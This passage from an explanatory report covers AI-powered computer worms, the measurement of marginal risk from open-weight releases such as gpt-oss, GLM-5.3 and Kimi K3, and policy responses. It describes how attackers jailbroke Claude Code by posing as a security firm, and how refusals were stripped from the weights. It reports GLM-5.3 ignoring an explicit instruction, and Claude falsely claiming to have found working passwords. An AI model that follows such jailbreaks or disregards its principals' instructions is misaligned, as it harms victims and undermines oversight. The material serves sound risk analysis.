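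But that copy still had the passwords and access to the pool. On a real network, a surviving copy on an ordinary office computer can't plan anything unless it can reach a machine that runs the model. Defenders could therefore start with the few machines that have powerful graphics processors. A worm might use stolen access to a hosted model instead, but the company hosting the model could then cut off that access.

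### A network without defenders

The 70 percent figure does not estimate what would happen to a real company, because every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. The team deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

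Some public claims about the worm went further than the results. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), Papernot said that defending against the worm would take "a perfectly secure system", but his team's paper recommends several imperfect measures. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) suggested that the worm could get in without known exploits, but 11 of the planted flaws came from a US government catalog of flaws that attackers already use. Owners could have fixed those by installing updates. Other machines had weak passwords or careless settings, which updates often don't fix.

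A worldwide outbreak would probably also require attack tools that work against very widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, used such tools, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the worms caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. They see the difficulty of developing such tools as the main obstacle to worms on that scale.

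The Toronto worm can instead combine many ordinary weaknesses, so it doesn't depend on one rare tool. But it needs days to work through a small network, and it would find fewer openings in a well-maintained one. Models that could develop the rare tools would remove much of that protection. Halstead and Righetti thought it was hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, without safeguards, would let many moderately skilled hackers develop them.

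### From graphics processors to television boxes

Few homes or small offices have a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, since one costs roughly $25,000 to $40,000. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-center processors shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory to run the model. Many of these possible hosts belong to companies with security staff.

Anthropic's October study, described earlier, looked at much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of device they tested. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes another test, in which the researchers connected 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. Each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anthropic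 Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026).

The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a worm that needed 300 model calls of 500 tokens each would take about four and a half days per target. The number and length of calls are only guesses, based on the "hundreds" of calls in Toronto. A single cheap device can run only a much weaker model. When Saxton ran a model with 1 billion weights on his home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

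The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they do not yet have a complete worm of this kind. Their tests of spreading between devices left out the login step, so the success rates are an upper bound, as Saxton notes. Guan and colleagues have kept their program private while they arrange access for vetted researchers, and no one else appears to have repeated their experiment. No one appears to have reported such a worm spreading outside a laboratory.

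In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. An expert quoted by Live Science made a similar point about Palisade's copying experiment, calling it a worm "with a planner attached". This is partly good news for enforcement, because defenders have long experience with worms. Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made that much harder.

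### Defenses that owners must supply

The main remaining defenses protect the machines a worm might take over. Almost all of them depend on people who neither built the model nor deployed the agent.

| Defense | Who must supply it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security updates | Software makers write them and owners install them | Attackers were using one of the three new flaws within 10 hours of its publication |
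| Dividing a network into separate parts | The network's owner | Some parts have to communicate for people to do their jobs |
| Checking authorization for every request | The network's owner | Stolen passwords may still pass |
| Watching for unusual traffic or computing load | The owner, or a company hosting the machines | A future worm could try to hide both |
| Disconnecting infected machines and replacing passwords | The owner | One missed copy can start the spread again |

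These defenses can help without being perfect. If the Toronto network had been split into three unconnected groups of 11 machines, a worm released in one group could have taken over at most 11. As with agents on rented servers, the number of copies falls if owners remove them faster than new ones start. The worm spreads more slowly than WannaCry did, so owners have more time to remove copies, although Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

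Heavy computing load is a promising sign of infection, because a worm that runs a language model can keep a graphics processor busy for hours. A company that paid $30,000 for the processor has good reason to track who is using it. The owner of a $55 television box probably doesn't monitor it at all. That owner also has little reason to spend money on security, since a stuttering picture may be the only effect they notice if the box helps a worm attack a hospital. Lawmakers could put more of the responsibility on companies that sell such devices in shops, which are usually easy to find, unlike whoever deployed the worm. For example, the law could require device makers to supply updates and to stop shipping devices with the same default password.

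AI can also help defenders. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, another University of Toronto professor, points out that the abilities a worm uses to find weaknesses can also help people fix them. Lie did not take part in the study, but Guan and colleagues thank him for his comments on the paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. A company can already use such agents on its own network, but agents that entered other people's computers without the owners' permission would be breaking in, just as the worm does.

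A developer planning to publish a model's weights could give defenders early access. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected this to reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release, but several participants doubted that four months would be long enough.

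## gpt-oss: measuring the added risk of releasing weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can ask how much danger the release would add to what already exists. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. Criminals sent false invoices and wrote worms long before language models, and anyone can already download a capable model. In 2025 OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss by first training the model to be as dangerous as possible.

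### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method. One of their examples is the automated search for security flaws in software, which works like this:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here, lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had free tools that search for flaws.
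3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the team knew of no attackers who had automated the search successfully with an open model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

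They judged the marginal risk low in this case but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and few defenses worked. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

The result depends on the baseline the release is compared with, which could be a world without AI, the same model behind an API, or the open models people already have. The method's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against the benefits of a release, cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over.

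The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, used the same idea a few months later. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if open weights increase it compared with closed models, other technology and weights already released. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, so it recommended monitoring. It also saw a problem with waiting, because the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was public.

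### Training gpt-oss to do harm

A developer can get some of that evidence earlier by attacking its own model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it published in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had a skilled team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

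OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using web-search tasks and expert material, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes. They trained another version for hacking, using 264 puzzles in which an agent breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

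OpenAI compared the results with o3, a hosted model that it had rated below "High" capability in both subjects. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open models | Against human experts |
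|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong expert's 36.4% |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the experts' 20% |
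| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not compared | No human score |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No human score |

The outside testing group SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with web browsing.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High capability. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version. OpenAI therefore considered the marginal risk small and published the weights.

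The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it is, because OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training. That makes the conclusion about biology more convincing. But biology was the only area where OpenAI considered whether the release would advance what open models could do. For hacking, which matters more for agents that might take over computers, it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

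The results for filtered training data were less encouraging. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* reported much better results from filtering, but it had removed far more of the relevant text.

### What the tests left out

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracked. They thought the model was far from High capability in this area and that a little more training would not change that. OpenAI did run its standard tests of the model's AI research ability.

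Neither document reports a test in which gpt-oss ran a business for weeks, opened accounts, rented servers or tried to keep itself running, although the AI Security Institute had already built RepliBench to test several of these steps. OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk therefore covers biology and, less thoroughly, hacking, but not maximizing agents.

The simulated networks came closest, since an agent had to carry out a long series of steps. The failures there and on the puzzles mostly had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The same faults would hurt an agent running a shop, so these results are some evidence that gpt-oss would have made a poor maximizer in 2025.

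But a better scaffold, the software around a model, can correct some of those faults. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds and acknowledged that more elaborate ones might have helped. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It tried a stronger scaffold on hacking but declined to use one for every test because it expected little gain. The Toronto worm suggests how much a scaffold can matter, because its model also dated from 2025 and could run on the same kind of processor as gpt-oss-120b. However, every machine the worm attacked had a planted weakness.

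Repeated attempts can also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for one searching public code offline. A goal loop can make those attempts without a person prompting each one.

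### The same steps for an open-ended agent

Suppose the threat is the abandoned agent from the section on SB 1047, which runs on open weights, tries to earn as much as it can and bills people who ordered nothing. The remaining five steps might look like this:

| Step | Answer for the abandoned agent |
|---|---|
| Existing risk | People send false invoices themselves, and hosted models can run in the same kind of loop |
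| Existing defenses | Email limits, fraud checks and identity checks, plus the host's monitoring if the model is hosted |
| Evidence of added risk | In real-business trials, agents annoyed strangers but mostly lost money; those trials did not isolate the effect of open weights |
| Ease of defense | Payment and email companies can tighten their limits, but nobody can recall the weights |
| Uncertainty | Whether agents will earn more than they cost, and how many people would run them |

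The evidence on the effect of open weights is weak because no trial appears to have measured it directly. Researchers would need to run the same agent twice, once through a monitored API and once on private hardware, and record how long it lasted and how much harm it did each time.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk where AI worsens an old danger, such as cyberattacks, but treats rogue AI as a new danger for which this method works less well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline without AI. An assessor can compare new frauds with a long history of earlier ones, but before AI, no program planned its own frauds after its owner had lost interest. It is more useful to compare such an agent with the same agent on a hosted model, which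 requires knowing how well hosts stop agents.

### A hosted model used for spying

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one well-documented case. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

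The group built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The group told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defenses. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six human decisions. Claude also slowed the attackers down by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work and by presenting public information as secret.

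The trained refusals failed, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation's extent, closed accounts as it found them, and warned the affected organizations. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so its total length is unknown. Closing the accounts may not have ended every intrusion, because the group seems to have handed its access to some networks to other teams.

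Hosted models remained useful to attackers in later cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every type of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted similar methods. In one case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

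These figures can't show whether hosted or open models cause more harm. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and nobody can count banned accounts for a model that people run on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

### What open weights add

A host can cut an agent off, but so can other companies the agent depends on. Let d be the harm an agent does per day. Suppose a host would stop it on day H, and somebody else, such as its payment processor, would stop it on day P. The harm that open weights add by removing the host is then:

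```
d · max(0, P − H)
```

If the agent cheats people out of $500 a day, and a host would catch it after 21 days but the payment processor only after 60, open weights add 39 days and $19,500 of harm. If the processor acts on day 14, open weights add nothing, because the processor stops the agent before a host would have noticed it. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on how well the rest of the economy is defended. The formula applies only if a deployer who loses a hosted account gives up. A deployer who opens another account the next day can do more harm with hosted models, so open weights add less.

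Anthropic's records also helped it identify the spies' targets so that it could warn them. If the spies had run an open model on their own computers, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves or learn of them from someone else.

With open weights, a deployer can also remove a model's refusals instead of deceiving it. Removing refusals matters less when each request looks innocent by itself, as many did in the spying campaign.

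Privacy is harder to weigh, because it also protects honest users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, but the same privacy lets a deployer run a fraudulent agent without anyone else reading its prompts. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models also let more people decide what AI may do, and make research and competition easier. Their method estimates only the risks, so a regulator would have to weigh these benefits separately.

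Finally, open models can be cheap to run. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, but running it takes one processor, and it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. The smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Lower running costs help an agent support itself and make it cheaper for a deployer to keep an unprofitable one running. A test of how well a model answers biology questions doesn't measure these costs. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect risk, but they based their estimates on test scores alone.

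### When each release becomes the next baseline

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured added risk. For example, on Moonshot's hacking tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, discussed earlier, was no more capable than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash but far more capable than Kimi K3.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. At first the company mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with it. If OpenAI had finished its assessment before those releases, the same weights would have looked like a bigger advance.

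If every developer accepts up to 10 percent more risk than the most dangerous open model already available, the increases can add up quickly. Even though nobody approves an increase of more than 10 percent, after 12 releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is about three times the original (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). After 24, it is nearly ten times.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels of risk without a clear jump in risk from any single release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say whether their baseline includes existing AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports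 that developers still use inconsistent baselines, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

The opposite approach is to fix the baseline, for example at the technology of 2023, and allow only a set amount of risk above it. The best objection is that this would block releases that make no difference to the risk. Once people can download a model above the limit, withholding an equally capable one leaves the first available and only denies the public another, perhaps safer, choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed standards could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

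That objection is strong when a release changes nothing, but equal test scores do not establish this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a related argument, that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival has done so. For misuse, that argument holds only if criminals already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The first condition could fail when a well-known developer releases a model no more capable than an obscure one. Some of the many people who downloaded gpt-oss-120b, for example, may never have considered a less familiar model.

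The argument is weaker still for agents that act without anyone directing them. A criminal who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second, but an agent getting out of control on one model does not prevent the same from happening on another. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, and adding a second such model roughly doubles the overall chance. With 20 independent models, the chance would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰), even though each developer could truthfully say that its model was no riskier than the others.

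Regulators could use a fixed baseline to measure how much the total risk had grown, and a comparison with existing models to estimate how much risk they could prevent by blocking the next release. If the total were too high but one more release added little, it might be better to strengthen banks, email services and networks against the models people already had. NTIA similarly warned in 2024 that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

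OpenAI's assessment included a version of each test. The High level was a fixed limit on capability, and the comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen measured what the release would add. Since gpt-oss passed both, its release does not show what OpenAI would have done with a model that exceeded the limit but was no more capable than existing open models.

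## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: near-frontier agents released to everyone

In 2025 OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little risk because people could already download similar models. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese developers published models that were much better at breaking into computers than any earlier open-weight model. This matters for maximizing agents because, as the Toronto worm showed, an agent that can take over computers doesn't need an account or a payment card.

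### Two releases in six weeks

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for the best earlier open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

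The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 its first foothold. A harder test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading US models did so for 20 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom license, TechInformed reports.

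Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Z.ai had deliberately included security exercises in the model's training, while Moonshot later removed them from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. It held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and gave selected security partners access first.

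It then released all 320 billion weights under the MIT license. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. Some experts consulted by Halstead and Righetti doubted that even four months would be enough.

### The CAISI and Anthropic assessments

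*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes the assessment of GLM-5.3 that CAISI published on September 17. CAISI rated the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but about four months behind the best US models. On the Chrome test it scored 61.1 percent, against 100 percent for the best US result. On ExploitGym it scored 9.4 percent, against 44.4 percent.

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on September 29. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3 produced a complete, working browser exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second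 set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, although some of the techniques work only for someone who has the weights. Vonk reports that removing the refusals from the weights cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and that an experienced team might need only $1,200. Both figures are far more than the tens of dollars Casper and colleagues estimated for fine-tuning, but modified copies were online within days of the release.

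Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its models' weights, so it benefits if customers or governments see open models as dangerous. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report describes GLM-5.3 as lacking meaningful safeguards without mentioning Z.ai's two-week delay. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model announced in April, which makes it look closer to the frontier than CAISI's comparison with the best US score does. CAISI also counted success differently, taking the best of three attempts and giving credit for partial exploits.

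Testers without a competing model reached broadly similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. The research group Epoch AI found that the model could compromise six recent releases of Firefox with about $1,000 of computing. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that a victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

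*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of 13 multistage attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

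That second result matters even to a deployer who wants to limit what her agent does. If she writes a $100 budget into the prompt, GLM-5.3 might ignore it when spending more would get the job done. The evidence comes from one narrow kind of instruction, so the model might follow a budget more reliably, but the risk is a good reason to set the limit on the payment card as well.

GLM-5.3 can also work for a long time with little supervision. In one of Anthropic's sessions, it worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention and produced a working attack from previously unreported flaws. Any goal loop requires this kind of persistence.

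### How far open models trail

Several groups have estimated how many months open models are behind closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The table draws on UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and CAISI's findings as reported by Vonk and in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

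| Source of estimate | Open models | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | General ability | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap in hacking has probably narrowed since 2025, but the two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by at least two months, so we cannot be sure by how much. A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If closed models improve suddenly, as UK AISI observed in April 2026, open models only five months behind may still be unable to do important things that closed models can.

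Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro has since become the leading open-weight model on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

UK AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking. The closest comparison for running a business is the vending simulation described earlier, where GLM-5.3 ended with about half as much money as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but still made a large profit. So an open model can already pursue an uncapped goal for a simulated year.

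An older model can also be the better choice for an agent that has to pay its own costs. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far as the others, but an agent that sells something simple, such as product descriptions, may make more profit with a model that costs a seventieth as much as Claude.

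These models are cheap to use, but not everyone can run them at home. GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, so most deployers would have to rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. Those companies can refuse a customer or close an account.

### Attacks since the releases

In October 2026, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, asked whether he had underestimated the danger. He thought the month showed that the hacking risks of AI were starting to appear. But his best guess was that more people were now working to repair software. He saw the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

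Disclosures are an ambiguous measure of harm because defenders also find flaws, and a flaw has to become public before most owners can fix it. No public evidence appears to link a catastrophic attack to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

Smaller attacks have increased. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

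The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. Some attackers used hosted models, so withholding weights would not have stopped them all. A host that discovers resold access can at least cut it off.

### The case for openness

Much of what researchers know about the safety of open models comes from studying released ones. The tests of TAR and TamperBench used models that Meta and others had published, so outsiders could repeat the tests without asking the developers. UK AISI, which warns that publishing a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk, also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

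Open models are also dependable, since nobody can withdraw them or raise their price. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how customers lost access to two hosted models in June. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A business that relied on an open model could have kept working as usual.

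That independence is especially valuable to people who handle confidential information. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorized security testing among the legitimate uses that need open models. It finds Anthropic's security concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

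Competition is part of the same argument. A startup can adapt GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission, and a customer unhappy with one hosting company can move the same model to another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is concerned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. This concern is serious even if the companies sincerely believe in the rules, because a large company can more easily afford the fixed cost of testing.

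Defenders can also use open models. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the site used open-weight models to help fend them off. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to an article on traeai. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

Anthropic's restricted program for Mythos Preview helped defenders a great deal too, finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but Anthropic chose who could take part. An open model also helps volunteers who maintain small but widely used software and would never have been chosen.

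Finally, publishing weights spreads power. If only a few companies can run the best models, they and the governments that control them can decide what everyone else may do with AI. Jeremy Howard warned in a 2023 essay on AI safety that strict licensing would concentrate power this way. Open weights would also reduce the damage if one of those companies used its agents to pursue money or influence without limit, since others would have comparable agents to compete or defend themselves with.

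The argument about power is the hardest to weigh because the danger it concerns may never arise but would be very hard to reverse. Releasing capable models openly also gives them to people who want to misuse them. And because the largest models are mainly useful to people with access to expensive hardware, openness spreads power to many companies, universities and governments, but not equally to everyone.

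The argument that capable models help defenders depends on how quickly people can respond. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, so a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers, provided that owners install the fix. In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that this holds in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute.

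### Bans, tests and export controls

Kimi K3 started a political dispute before its weights were public. Amodei's statement mentions reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, technology companies released a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the dozens that signed.

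OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios had reported that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were both critical of open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign. The other developers did not stay in full agreement for long. On August 17, after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

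Amodei replied to critics on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that prohibiting American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same argument applies to maximizing agents, because even if law-abiding retailers obeyed the ban, someone who starts an anonymous agent and leaves it unattended would probably ignore it.

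He proposed three other measures:

- The US should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one to gain much of its ability cheaply.
- Governments should require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever it comes from.

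The testing proposal would at first treat dangerous hosted and open models alike, and use the results to determine whether openness adds risk. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That answers part of the complaint that the proposal would entrench large companies, though a startup that builds on a large open model would still depend on that model passing.

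Testing can restrict releases only if someone decides what result would block one, and Amodei's statement doesn't specify that result. Users who run an open model themselves can get around its refusals, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted when it assessed GLM-5.2. A fair test would therefore also have to judge the model without those refusals.

Export controls can restrict some things that a ban on use cannot. Khawam argues that they can still work after a developer has lost control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The June order had a large effect because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. The US government has no similar way to shut down a model whose weights Z.ai has published and thousands of people may have copied.

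Chips are a more promising chokepoint because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Restricting them could slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the current one people can run. Amodei expects chip controls to hold back China's models mainly by making them harder to train. The controls would also slow harmless research and give Chinese companies more reason to develop chips that the US cannot control.

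An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen computer systems instead. That seems right for models people can already download, but less convincing for future models, because even a few months' delay gives defenders more time to strengthen their systems.

### China's own debate

Beijing may make the most influential decision about open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not settled on a policy. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", which many people took as a promise to keep publishing. But he also called for security and controllability, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

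China has good reasons to allow publication. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and bring startups attention, investment and talented staff. They also make the chip shortage less of a problem, since a company that can't serve all its users can let them run the model elsewhere. And they put pressure on American companies' prices. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

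Webster is confident that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights. It evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too risky. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop them, because China already checks identities and monitors communication closely, and the best models need expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that Beijing would act over a hacking threat to Chinese interests.

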